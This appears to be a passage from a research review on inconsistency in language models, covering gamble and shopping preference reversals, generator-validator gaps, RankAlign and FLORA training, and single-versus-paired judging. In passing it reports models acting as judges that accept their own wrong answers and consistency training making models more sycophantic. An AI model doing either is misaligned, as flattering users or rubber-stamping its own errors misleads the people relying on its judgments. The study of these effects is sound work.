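Tied prices can also make a model look inconsistent when it isn't. If a model prices every bet at its average payoff, two bets with the same average get the same price, and q is 0.5. If the model always chooses the safer bet in such pairs, p is 1, the inconsistency rate and the lower bound are both 50 percent, and every disagreement is in the classic direction. But the model's choices and prices don't conflict, because it is indifferent between the bets and chooses the safer one only to break the tie. Some of the 28 pairs had nearly equal average payoffs, so ties could explain part of the result, particularly at the highest reasoning setting, where a model is more likely to do the arithmetic. Recalculating the rates without tied prices would show how much of the result they explain.

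### Newer models and expected value

If models increasingly calculate average payoffs, reversals between gambles might fade on their own. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens (a made-up currency) or a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and estimated the sure amount at which each model switched away from the gamble. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, which is cautious because the gamble is worth 10 on average. GPT-5.1 switched at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, and both count as neutral because the sure amounts increased in whole tokens.

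Earlier models in the series came closer to neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning first, both of which make the average easier to calculate. Showing the amounts together or separately made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, but Claude Opus 5's switching point still moved by about 1.5 tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues infer that many newer models are more stable because they calculate, and a calculation gives the same result however the question is worded or presented. This would also explain why the highest reasoning setting reduced inconsistency in the gamble experiment. But the researchers inferred values from choices and never asked for a price, so their results can't show whether the gap between choosing and pricing has closed.

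Models also don't always choose by calculating the average payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for gambles worth $10 on average, but for gambles worth $10 million it would give up about 8 percent of the average payoff for a sure thing. In some realistic scenarios, such as decisions about agricultural policy, most of the instability came from adding a sentence that told the model its goal was to maximize a particular quantity. Without that sentence, the prompt didn't specify whether to maximize or to be careful. Judging two apology emails is more like the policy decision than the gamble, because an email has no average payoff to calculate. Progress on gambles is therefore weak evidence that models have become consistent judges of written answers.

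### A single dollar value for flights, apartments and hotels

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) studied shopping rather than gambles. Six models answered questions on behalf of a person who had described what they wanted, such as a traveler who said "Keeping the fare low is my main priority." In some questions, the models estimated the most this person would pay for a single item, without seeing a listed price. In others, they saw two items with their listed prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the offers.

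If the model has one dollar value for each item, its answers to the two kinds of question must agree. Suppose it gives $400 as the most the traveler would pay for flight X, listed at $360, and $330 for flight Y, listed at $220. Buying X leaves the traveler $40 better off and buying Y $110, so Y is the better offer by $70. When shown both offers, the model should answer that Y could cost $70 more and still be as good an offer as X. Ford and colleagues ran this check, the price-difference test, on 48 pairs of offers for each model.

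The path test uses only questions about pairs. If offer Z beats X by $30 and Y beats Z by $40, then Y should beat X by $70. Ford and colleagues compared the direct answer with the sum of the two steps in 96 cases per model. Because both come from the same kind of question, the test gives some idea of how inconsistent a model is even when the mode stays the same.

Each model received each of 300 questions 15 times, for a total of 4,500 calls. The table shows how often the data ruled out equality between the two estimates, meaning that a 95 percent confidence interval for their difference excluded zero. It also shows how often there was a supported reversal, meaning that the two estimates favored different offers and each estimate's own interval excluded zero.

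| Model | Price-difference test: equality rejected | Price-difference test: supported reversal | Path test: equality rejected | Path test: supported reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 68.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 53.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 55.2% | 2.1% |
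| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 6.2% | 0.0% |

Every model failed the price-difference test more often than the path test, so changing the kind of question added to the disagreement already present among answers to the questions about pairs.

A rejected equality is much weaker evidence than a reversal. If the model had said that flight Y could cost $50 more, instead of the $70 implied by its item prices, both answers would still favor Y and lead to the same booking. If it had said that Y must become $30 cheaper, the assistant would book a different flight depending on which question its developer had used. With enough calls, even a $2 discrepancy would become statistically clear. A model whose answers about pairs were always half the size implied by its item prices would keep failing the price-difference test, even though both kinds of question would favor the same offer in every pair.

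Equality also depends on Ford and colleagues' assumption that an offer's worth is the item's value minus its price. This formula leaves out people with tight budgets. Someone with $300 in the bank might have stable preferences that don't fit it.

The hotel results show that a model's answers can fit poorly with any single set of dollar values and still produce few reversals. Ford and colleagues looked for the set of dollar values that best fitted all of a model's answers. The best set was off by 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the listed price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 percent for hotels. Yet the six models together produced only one supported reversal in 72 hotel comparisons, against 12 in 108 for flights. The hotels ranged from half a star to five stars and from $100 to $1,000 a night, so one offer may often have been so much better that a large error in dollars did not change which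 one won.

Some of the reversals could be due to chance. If the two kinds of question agreed on average, chance would still produce a supported reversal in up to about one comparison in 40, or roughly one among the 48 for each model. GPT-5.5 and Qwen had one each. Claude had six and Llama five, which is hard to attribute to chance, even though some comparisons share answers. The test can also miss reversals, because it doesn't count a reversal when either estimate is imprecise. Since Ford and colleagues built the offers for the experiment, a developer can't use the percentages to estimate how often reversals would occur among real listings.

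A smaller check split a single change, such as a longer flight, into finer and finer steps. With two steps, the sum of the answers for each step differed from the direct answer for the whole change by 0.5 to 8.3 percent of the price, depending on the model. With 16 steps, it differed by 10.5 to 36.2 percent. The check covered only four paths, but small errors evidently can accumulate when a system builds a ranking from many narrow comparisons.

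Ford and colleagues did not preregister the study externally, but they fixed the prompts and the analysis before looking at the full results. They used pilot runs to choose wording that models understood and that produced usable numbers, without considering how consistent the models' answers were.

Other recent work on prices mostly has models either choose between options or name prices, but not both. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers what models would pay for features of a hotel room from their choices between rooms at different prices. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) infers what they would pay for environmental outcomes from their votes on a tax. For one outcome in a local watershed, the votes implied that Claude Sonnet 5 would pay $1,155 a year and GPT-5.6 Terra $1,623, compared with an average of $316 for people. Either study could test for reversals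 by also asking the same models to name a figure for each feature or outcome. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does compare settings, and found that preferences from standard economic tasks did not consistently predict what models do in games.

### Separate calls, missing stakes and recall

In a human reversal, the same person gives both answers, but in the model experiments the choice and the two prices come from separate calls. The inconsistency rate is calculated by pairing them at random. In the first Oregon experiment, students chose the P-bet 51 percent of the time and priced it higher 12 percent of the time, which gives an inconsistency rate of 51 percent under the same formula. The students' actual rate was 46 percent, so random pairing overstated it somewhat.

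With separate calls, a model may also approach the same bet in different ways. One reply might calculate the average payoff, and the next might start from the risk of winning nothing. Each reply could be coherent on its own, with the disagreement arising only from the difference in approach. Asking all three questions in one conversation would avoid this, but the model could then adjust its later answers to match its first. Separate calls are more relevant to reward modeling because developers who collect AI feedback typically collect each judgment in its own call.

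None of the models stood to win or lose anything. People still reversed their preferences when real money was at stake, so imaginary stakes are unlikely to be the main cause, but they could still affect the size of the gap. Mikaelson and colleagues told models that their final number of tokens would decide, for example, how many extra processor cores the model received or how much cash a person got. Of the 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were toward more caution. It's unclear whether the models treated these consequences as real. If caution affects choices more than prices, experiments without stakes would understate the gap.

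A more serious objection is that the models might be reproducing published results on preference reversal, since the classic bets appear in textbooks and decades of papers. Experiments with an earlier generation of models give this some support. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked models six well-known questions about preferences, including one in which people avoid a risk when the outcomes are described as gains but accept it when the same outcomes are described as losses. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question, and the later, larger Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback was partly responsible for the increase, but better recall of the literature would produce the same trend.

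Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested directly whether reading about a bias can induce it in language models. They gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 the abstract of one of three papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, then offered them a series of coin tosses. One abstract reported that people weigh losses almost twice as much as gains, another about 1.3 times as much, and the third hardly more. The stronger the effect in the abstract, the more loss-averse the model's choices were, even though the papers described loss aversion as a bias. However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which could reasonably be read as an instruction to copy the abstract. The result may therefore not extend to papers that a model recalls from training without being prompted to apply them.

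Recall of the experiment also doesn't explain the gamble study well. A model could recognize the classic pair of bets when choosing between them, but each pricing call showed only one bet and didn't indicate that it belonged to a pair. Recognizing the experiment might even make a model more consistent, if it had learned that reversals are considered mistakes. Imitation is a more plausible explanation, because a model trained on the writing of people who overvalue long shots could overprice them without recognizing any experiment.

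The gamble study proposes repeating the experiment with gambles that don't resemble the textbook ones. If the gap between choosing and pricing vanished when the same probabilities and payoffs appeared as, say, sales leads with odd amounts of money, recall of the textbook gambles would be the likely cause. Some models also reversed on Ford and colleagues' flights and apartments, which look nothing like the classic bets, so recall can't explain all the disagreement between modes, although it may well enlarge the effect in gambles.

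### Scale compatibility and its rivals

Scale compatibility predicts that the large prize will count for more when the answer is in dollars, and the models' errors tend in that direction. The gamble study presents scale compatibility as one possible explanation, which its experiment can't separate from the others.

Reversals could also come from pricing errors, even if the model gives the prize no special attention. An 80 percent chance of $12.50 (the P-bet) and a 40 percent chance of $25 (the $-bet) are both worth $10 on average. A sensible price for a bet lies between zero and its prize, so a price can be at most $2.50 too high for the P-bet but up to $15 too high for the $-bet. Guesses spread evenly over each range would average $6.25 for the P-bet and $12.50 for the $-bet. If a model guessed in some calls and calculated in the rest, it would price the $-bet higher more often than not.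 Such errors are not symmetric, so the rule about the two sides of one half would not protect against them. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) proposes another explanation for reversals in people, which is that they come from how difficult the options are to compare.

Ford and colleagues found reversals even though both of their questions ask for dollars, so a reversal doesn't require a change of units. The questions differ in whether the model sees one item or two, much like the hiring study in which people judged programmers alone or side by side. Scale compatibility might still play a part, because the listed dollar prices appear only in the questions about pairs. If models gave those prices too much weight, the reversals should tend to favor the cheaper offer when the model sees both. The number of reversals alone isn't enough to tell whether they do.

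An experiment in Zheng's *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (2026) supports the more general idea that different modes draw on different information. Models looked at irrelevant images, then chose between a safe and a risky asset, and separately estimated the probability that the risky asset was good. Pleasant images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but had little effect on the estimates. However, the models did not price anything, and a mood carried over from an image is very different from overweighting a prize.

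A more direct test would be to have a model answer with a probability instead of a price, by stating what chance of winning $40 would be exactly as good as each bet. Scale compatibility predicts that probabilities would then count for more, which should favor the P-bet. Careless guessing would not cause this shift, because the answer has the same range for both bets. The sure-sum method that Tversky and his colleagues used would also show whether models overprice the $-bet or underprice the P-bet relative to their own choices. The data so far suggest that scale compatibility explains the models' behavior, but do not establish it.

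## Tests of whether models endorse the answers they generate

Arithmetic and trivia questions have correct answers, so researchers can ask a model for an answer, ask the same model whether that answer is right, and check both replies against an answer key. They call disagreement between the two replies the generator-validator gap. When a model's choices between gambles conflict with the prices it puts on them, there is no answer key to show which are wrong.

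### Six tasks and a remedy

In June 2023 Li and colleagues tested models on six tasks: adding and subtracting, changing one number in an equation to reach a new total, answering trivia questions, rewriting sentences in a given style, replying harmlessly to harmful questions, and writing as a persona whose beliefs clashed with the assignment. The two arithmetic tasks and the harmful questions included requests for wrong answers, so that a model couldn't score well by always saying "correct". The other three tasks had the model pick between two options, so they test comparison rather than validation. Random guessing would score 50 percent on every task.

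GPT-4 was consistent 75.8 percent of the time, and Alpaca-30B, a weaker open model, 59.9 percent. GPT-4's average leaves out the harmful questions, because the model gave them all the same stock reply. Its scores ranged from 95 percent on trivia to 52 percent on personas.

The persona task shows that a model's answer and its later judgment can be inconsistent without expressing conflicting opinions. In one example, the prompt asks for a text on the benefits of the Second Amendment in the voice of a gun control advocate, and the reply begins by calling the right to bear arms critical. When then asked whether a gun control advocate or a Second Amendment advocate is more likely to have written the text, the model picks the Second Amendment advocate. This judgment is sensible, but the pair counts as inconsistent because the model failed to write in character.

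Li and colleagues also used agreement to select training data. They collected Alpaca's answers and verdicts, discarded every pair in which the two disagreed, and trained the model on the rest. They then repeated the process with the improved model. This method, called consistency fine-tuning, needs no human labels. The table averages the results over the six tasks. Alpaca starts at 65 percent instead of 60 mainly because it wrote out its reasoning on the arithmetic tasks in this experiment.

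| | Consistency | Quality of generated answers | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 64% | 80% |
| After one round | 86% | 76% | 87% |
| After two rounds | 93% | 77% | 88% |
| After three rounds | 94% | 74% | 88% |

Training without filtering out the inconsistent pairs left consistency at 63 percent, so the improvement in consistency came from the filter. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came in the first round. On the equation task, the share of correct answers fell from 63 percent after one round to 48 percent after three, while consistency rose from 82 to 97 percent.

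Filtering by agreement works when a model's errors in judging are independent of its errors in generating. Suppose a model generates the right answer 64 percent of the time, and its verdicts are correct 80 percent of the time for right and wrong answers alike. Out of 100 answers, it will accept 51 right ones and 7 wrong ones, so 88 percent of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts the same 51 right answers but half of the wrong ones, it accepts 18 wrong answers, and the share that are right drops to 74 percent.

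There is good evidence that models repeat their mistakes when they judge their own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, had six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling them which model had produced each answer. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A judge that accepted 30 percent of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 50 and 79 percent of comparable wrong answers of its own. This is related to self-preference, but it may mean that the same false belief produces both the answer and the verdict. Either way, a model can score well on consistency because it makes the same mistakes when answering and judging.

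### The generative AI paradox

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models learn to produce expert-like work without needing to understand it, whereas people usually have to understand something before they can produce it well. The study compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On 10 of them, at least one model generated better responses than people but was worse at picking the correct response from a list. On seven, this held for both models.

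The models did worst when the errors in the wrong options were subtle. GPT-4 always picked the correct summary of a document when the alternatives were about something else, but only 19 percent of the time when the alternatives contained small errors. People did well with both kinds. In another test, GPT-4 answered questions about texts it had written. One was a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, but GPT-4 answered that they had sketched only one design.

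The paradox is a claim about models relative to people, so a model could be better at selecting than at generating and still fit it, as long as people were even better at selecting. In the study's picture tests, accuracy was higher for selecting than for generating, but separate models did the drawing and the selecting. In most of the language tests, the models weren't judging their own answers either, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model endorses what it writes.

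*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) had models answer 905 trivia questions and then grade answers from several models. GPT-4 answered 88 percent of the questions correctly but graded other models' answers with only 80 percent accuracy. This gap is weaker evidence of poor grading than it seems, because grading accuracy depends on whose answers are graded. GPT-4 graded GPT-3.5's answers with 88 percent accuracy and PaLM-2's with 87 percent. The average was low because of the weakest model, Vicuna-13B, whose answers often continued into new questions.

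The other two graders, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2, were less accurate on GPT-4's answers (78 and 79 percent) than if they had marked every answer correct (about 88 percent). The models were more likely to mark answers correct when the answers were their own. GPT-4 withheld a "correct" grade from about 8 percent of its own answers and GPT-3.5 from about 18 percent, mostly by answering "I don't know".

### Validating ahead of generating

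In most later studies, models judge answers better than they generate them. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models about 32 concepts, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. When their definition was correct, they still misclassified about 28 percent of examples, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. In the same cases, 40 percent of the examples they wrote themselves were wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme.

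*The Future of Facts* traces how the gap arises during training. The experiment trained eight open models on paraphrases of invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, so that no model could have seen the facts before. All eight learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce it declined faster than their ability to recognize it.

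The researchers then changed the answer in the training sentences. The models soon generated only the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. That is not always a mistake, since a disease can have two cures and the training sentences gave no indication that the old one had stopped working. A stricter test used the weekly music chart, where only one song can hold each position in a given week. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were less likely to reject a song that had held the position the week before or after than to reject another song from the top ten. This could be either a lingering effect of overlapping facts or ordinary uncertainty about dates.

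GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 also answered questions about stock market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They could neither produce nor recognize the answers for obscure items, and could do both for widely reported ones. For items between these extremes, they were better at recognizing answers than producing them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time, but it accepted the right score 80 percent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 percent of the time. These rates imply that if one person asked it about the right score and another about a wrong one, it would accept only the right score in about 70 percent of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in about 2 percent. More reasoning didn't close the gap between recognizing and producing answers. In OpenAI's models, it mainly made them more likely to accept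 answers, whether right or wrong.

*UQ* (2025), a paper on unsolved questions, also reports that models' advantage at validating answers over generating them tends to grow as they become more capable. The trend is noisy, and models that answer better don't always validate better. For example, OpenAI's o3 validated more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These findings are compatible with the human comparison in *The Generative AI Paradox*. A model may recognize facts better than it recalls them and still be much worse than a person at spotting a small error in a long summary. The difficulty of judging also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. Rejecting "banana" as the capital of France takes less knowledge than rejecting "London".

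### Whether good answerers make good judges

Developers often use the model that answers best as the judge. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Do Before You Judge*, using 11 judges and 21 tasks. Better answerers were generally better judges. Each model also scored much higher as a judge on questions it had answered correctly. On difficult multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash's judging score was 91 for the questions it had got right and 35 for those it had got wrong.

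Most of that difference could arise without any skill in judging. The score, called F1, combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts. A judge that accepts everything would have an F1 of 95 if 90 percent of the answers were right, as they might be for easy questions, and 33 if 20 percent were right. Judges tend to get easy questions right, and so do the models they judge. All 11 judges leaned toward acceptance, and the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right.

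Lin and colleagues therefore looked at individual questions and controlled for whether the answer being judged was right. The remaining correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never reached 0.5. Some of these correlations are low partly because the best models missed too few of the grade-school mathematics problems to show much of a relationship. But the correlations were also mostly weak on the harder questions, where the judges made many mistakes.

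Showing each judge its own earlier answer as a reference raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average. The procedure nearly guarantees such an increase, because it makes a model's judgments follow its earlier answers, including the wrong ones. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own will be right whenever its own answer is right, but will reject every correct answer to a question it got wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, the method beat ordinary judging only for models that could answer more than half of them.

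Generating and checking solutions also respond differently to training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained to check their own solutions became much better at checking, even when the solutions came from another model. Models trained only to generate solutions improved little at checking, and some got worse.

### Ranking every candidate answer

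All these tests evaluate single answers. A preference reversal concerns the order of at least two, so *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares whole rankings. It scores each candidate answer twice, once from the probability that the model generates it and once from the probability that the model says "Yes" when asked whether it is correct. On this view, a consistent model's two sets of scores should be highly correlated.

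The gap can run in either direction. Gemma 2 2B favors "Yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but it is unlikely to complete "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". That completion is less likely than the answers in 553 of the other test items. The model's most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", but it answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

The RankAlign training method takes two question-and-answer pairs, w and l, where the model is clearly more likely to generate the answer in w. It then adjusts the model to reduce

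loss = −log σ(log P(Yes | w) − log P(Yes | l))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the Bradley-Terry penalty with the model's own generating probabilities in the role of the labeler. Training raised the correlation by an average of 0.32 across models and tasks. On a test of categories like the poodle question, it rose from 0.76 to 0.94 for Gemma.

Accuracy sometimes fell sharply as agreement rose. On trivia questions, the correlation between Gemma's generating and judging rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of correct answers it validated fell from 64 to 40 percent. Gemma also got worse at generating answers. Its mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right answer ranks first, one half when it ranks second, and so on, fell from 0.53 to 0.10. The Llama models lost much less accuracy in generating.

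The correlation also may not be the right target. A person would finish the poodle sentence with "dog" while still believing that poodles are mammals. Training a model to validate "mammal" less readily because people seldom say it there would make the model more consistent by this measure but less accurate.

### What a consistent agent would do

The correction for familiar phrases that Rodriguez and colleagues proposed in 2026 addresses this problem. They derived it by imagining an agent that is unsure which answers are correct and assigns a probability to each of many possible answer keys. V is the total probability of the keys that mark a given answer correct, and a consistent agent validates that answer with probability V.

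To generate an answer, the agent draws one key at random according to those probabilities and names an answer that the key marks correct. Several answers may qualify, and the agent says some more often than others because they are more familiar. Let s be the average probability of naming this particular answer when the key marks it correct. The agent never names an answer that its key marks incorrect, so the overall probability of generating it is

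G = V × s

When someone requests a wrong answer, the agent does the opposite and names one that its key marks incorrect. If s′ is the average probability of naming this answer when the key marks it incorrect, then

G′ = (1 − V) × s′

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

V / (1 − V) = (G / G′) × r, where r = s′ / s

The result is exact as long as V is neither 0 nor 1. If the agent names the answer equally often whenever it fits the request, then r = 1 and the odds of validating it are G/G′.

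Suppose someone asks such an agent to name a noble gas. It is fairly sure that xenon is one and nitrogen is not, but nitrogen comes to mind much more readily.

| | Xenon | Nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is a noble gas (V) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of naming it when it fits the request (s and s′) | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Probability when asked for a noble gas (G) | 0.018 | 0.05 |
| Probability when asked for a wrong answer (G′) | 0.002 | 0.45 |
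| G / G′ | 9 | 1/9 |
| V / (1 − V) | 9 | 1/9 |

The agent is almost three times as likely to generate nitrogen as xenon, yet it validates xenon and rejects nitrogen. It generates and validates from the same beliefs, so this reversal is consistent. Dividing G by G′ recovers those beliefs.

The weak point is r, which nobody can observe. Suppose the agent names xenon 2 percent of the time when it thinks xenon is correct, but 10 percent of the time when it thinks xenon is incorrect and wants a plausible wrong answer. G′ becomes 0.01, and G / G′ falls to 1.8. Treating r as 1 would then suggest that the agent gives xenon a 64 percent chance of being a noble gas, when it gives it 90 percent. If r were the same for every answer, the ranking would not change, because all the odds would be multiplied equally, but the ranking can be wrong if some answers are especially tempting as wrong answers.

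Language models also differ from the imagined agent in that they have no stored set of answer keys and get little practice during training in producing wrong answers on request. In untrained models, the wrong-answer correction raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.25 for instruction following, from 0.34 to 0.39 for coding, and from 0.32 to 0.48 for naming members of categories. The no-prompt correction, which takes less compute, helped more on instruction following and slightly more on categories, but it lowered the correlation for coding.

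### Training with the correction

Rodriguez and colleagues turned this relation into a training method called FLORA. Given two answers to the same prompt, FLORA trains the model to give a higher corrected generating score to the one it validates more strongly. The loss has the same form as in RankAlign, but the generator learns from the validator. Where labels exist, FLORA also trains the model to generate correct answers and give correct verdicts. It drops labeled pairs whose labels contradict the ranking, so that the model doesn't learn to suppress an answer known to be correct.

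The table shows the correlation between validating and corrected generating scores on prompts that were not used in training.

| Task and model | Untrained | RankAlign | FLORA, no-prompt correction | FLORA, wrong-answer correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma 2 9B | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Instructions, Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Coding, Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
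| Coding, Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Categories, Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Categories, Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With the better version chosen in each row, FLORA clearly beat RankAlign in the first three rows and roughly matched it in the others. The choice of version matters a lot for Gemma on instructions, where the wrong-answer correction didn't improve results. That test also had only 20 prompts. Verdict accuracy held steady or improved on instructions and coding, and fell by at most a few points on categories.

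It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the correction itself. Removing it during training reduced the correlation from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemma on coding, but by less than 0.02 on the other two tasks. On instructions, the correction had a larger effect on how well generating scores separated correct from incorrect answers. For Qwen on coding, ordinary training on labeled examples produced better separation than FLORA but less agreement between the modes.

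The coding results have another problem. To create answers that were correct but unlikely, the researchers rewrote the variable names in all the correct programs in capital letters. This makes familiarity a bigger obstacle than it would be in ordinary code. A model could also learn to favor capital letters and seem to have become better at recognizing correct programs.

FLORA's tests score fixed lists of answers, and Rodriguez and colleagues did not show that the single answer a user would receive improves. The theory also treats every answer as either right or wrong, which suits factual questions, such as those about noble gases, better than requests for essays or apology emails.

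### Consistency as a training goal

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that consistency should be a general aim of training. Developers normally grade each output separately, which can't reveal a contradiction between two outputs that both look reasonable. They propose adding a term to the training objective that scores related outputs together. They warn that this term needs to be combined with one tied to correct answers or external rewards, because a model can be perfectly consistent in trivial ways, such as by always giving the same reply. They also cite experiments in which consistency training made deliberately flawed models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

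A consistency term alone doesn't specify which side should change. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a model's stated rules about which requests it refuses. At first, another model that read the rules could predict refusals only 36 percent of the time. Training the model to rewrite its rules to match its behavior raised this to 92 percent. Training the behavior to match the rules instead cut the model's failure rate on a test of harmful requests from 15 percent to 0.5 percent, without many more refusals of harmless ones. Both procedures reduce the same inconsistency, but if the rules state that the model refuses discriminatory requests and it actually complies with them, the first trains it to correct the stated rule, while the second trains it to refuse the requests.

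The same choice arises between generating and validating. RankAlign moves the validator toward the generator, and FLORA moves the generator toward the validator. FLORA's direction makes sense when the validator is more accurate. Rodriguez and colleagues chose tasks where it was, which they needed an answer key to determine.

### How much of the gap is real conflict

Uncertainty, like the familiarity of a phrase, can make a consistent agent reject its own answer. Suppose it thinks a basketball score has a 40 percent chance of being 98–91 and that three other scores have a 20 percent chance each. Its best guess is 98–91, but if asked whether that was the score, it should say no, because the guess is probably wrong. When a model is unsure, a generated answer that fails validation is therefore weak evidence of conflict. In 2023, 24 percent of GPT-4's pairs were inconsistent, but this doesn't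 show that 24 percent were in conflict, especially since the figure also includes failures to follow instructions and any disagreement that would have appeared if the same question had been asked twice.

Other errors hide conflict. A lenient judge accepts answers that a more careful one would reject, and a judge with the same false belief as the generator will endorse its mistakes. There could therefore be more or less conflict than a consistency score suggests.

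Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one score that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. With whichever correction worked better, that share rose from about 3 percent to 19 percent for instructions, from 12 percent to 15 percent for coding, and from 10 percent to 25 percent for categories. At least three quarters of the variation remained unexplained. Some of that must be conflict, but it also includes noise, errors in estimating G′, and the unknown r, so it is better treated as a generous upper limit on conflict than as a measurement of it.

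Conflicts between generating and judging are clearest when the model has all the information it needs, such as for a sum it can do or a rhyme it has just written, because uncertainty and familiarity are then poor explanations. Current models usually generate and validate well-documented facts correctly, so their answers and judgments seldom conflict. The large gaps for half-remembered facts are real differences in ability, but recognizing an answer the model can't recall is not the same as preferring a different one. Average correlations and consistency rates don't measure how often the ranking of two specific answers systematically reverses between generating and judging.

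## How verdicts differ between scoring answers singly and comparing them in pairs

A model's judgments can conflict with each other as well as with what it generates. When a model scores two answers separately, the scores imply a ranking, which developers use to turn ratings into preference pairs. But that ranking can contradict the same model's verdict when it compares the two answers side by side.

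### How two scores can contradict a comparison

Suppose someone asks what to check before buying a used car. Answer A lists 14 useful checks in clumsy prose, and Answer B lists 6 in polished prose. A judge marks each answer out of 7 for coverage and out of 7 for writing, then averages that answer's two marks.

| | Coverage | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, scored alone | 5 | 3 | 4 |
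| Answer B, scored alone | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Answer A, beside B | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Answer B, beside A | 3 | 5 | 4 |

A judge who sees only one list has little idea whether six checks is many or few, so both lists get a 5 for coverage and B wins on its writing. When the judge sees the lists side by side, the difference in coverage is obvious and A wins. The judge gives coverage and writing equal weight both times. People's preferences between the two programmers reversed in much the same way, depending on whether they judged them separately or together.

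Comparing answers in pairs doesn't always help. If B differed from A only in sounding more confident, that difference would also stand out more in a comparison than when scoring each answer singly, even though it wouldn't make B a better answer.

Other conflicts come from the formats. On a scale of whole numbers, answers worth 3.6 and 4.4 both score 4, but a judge comparing them can still pick a winner. Judges comparing two answers also sometimes choose one because of its position. Researchers usually ask in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes, so a tie can mean either that the judge finds the answers equal or that position decided the verdict. A conflict rate that counts ties therefore includes many cases that are not reversals.

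### Ratings and rankings in 2023

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on answers that Alpaca-7B, a small open model, gave to about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 and human annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, picked the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. Ratings and rankings disagreed in about 60 percent of pairs for both humans and GPT-3.5, but most of those disagreements involved a tie.

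| | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) | People (500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Among pairs that had a winner in both formats, the winners were still opposite in 38 percent of cases for GPT-3.5 and 34 percent for people, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since one annotator's verdicts on a sample of comparisons matched the majority of three others only about 63 percent of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie.

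The annotators' explanations suggest that some conflicts arose because they weighed different qualities in the two formats. In one case, those comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those rating the answers singly marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

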